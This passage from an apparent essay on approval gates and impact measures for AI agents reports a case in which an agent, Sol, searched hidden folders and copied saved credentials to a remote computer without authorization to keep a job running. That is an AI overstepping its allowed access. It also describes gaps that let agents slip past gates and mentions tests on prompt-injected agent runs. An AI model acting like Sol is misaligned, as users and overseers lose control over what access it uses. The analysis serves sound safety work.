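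The program in *Can You Undo It?* handles this by tracking the session. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. *Can You Undo It?* tests the gate on recordings of agents that had received malicious instructions. In 29 runs where the attack worked and the harmful action could be identified, the gate would have stopped to ask every time, while a rule of asking before every change would have done so in 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating web fetches as a possible leak. A smaller gap is that the scheme ignores incidental notifications. If changing a shared document also emails everyone who follows it, the rating covers only the change to the document.

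Small reversible actions can also add up. Suppose an agent makes 500 bookings that each cost £10 to cancel. Kang and colleagues score a series by its worst step, so the 500 bookings get the same score as one, although cancelling them all would cost £5,000. The budget that *Can You Undo It?* allows for R2 actions would run out long before the 500th booking, but R1 actions have no budget. An agent could rename 10,000 files one at a time, with permission for each, and leave an office unable to find its files until someone noticed. A training penalty would accumulate over those steps, but a gate would need to keep a running total to do the same.

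The third omission is a gain in access or resources. Suppose an administrator invites an agent to join a group that can see and change the company's payroll, and the invitation expires tonight. The agent can leave the group at any time, so joining is easy to reverse. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) would still penalize joining heavily if the auxiliary goals included reading the payroll or changing a salary, as it did for taking the master key from the table.

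*Can You Undo It?* covers part of this by putting changes to access and credentials in R3, though it acknowledges that the class mixes two different ideas. The fix works only if the gate recognizes the call as a change of access. In another case from OpenAI's monitoring, a job on a remote computer couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied them to that computer and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorized it to move credentials. On its face, this was only file copying, which anyone could undo by deleting the copies.

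AUP might have missed it as well. Sol could already read those folders, so if it had done nothing for one step, it could still have copied the credentials on the next. Copying them would therefore hardly have changed its attainable utilities. To register the gain, a designer would have to calculate what the agent could achieve using only the credentials its user had approved. Ordinary access control would be simpler and requires no measure of impact. The designer would list the accounts and machines the user has approved, and the gate would require approval before the agent used any others.
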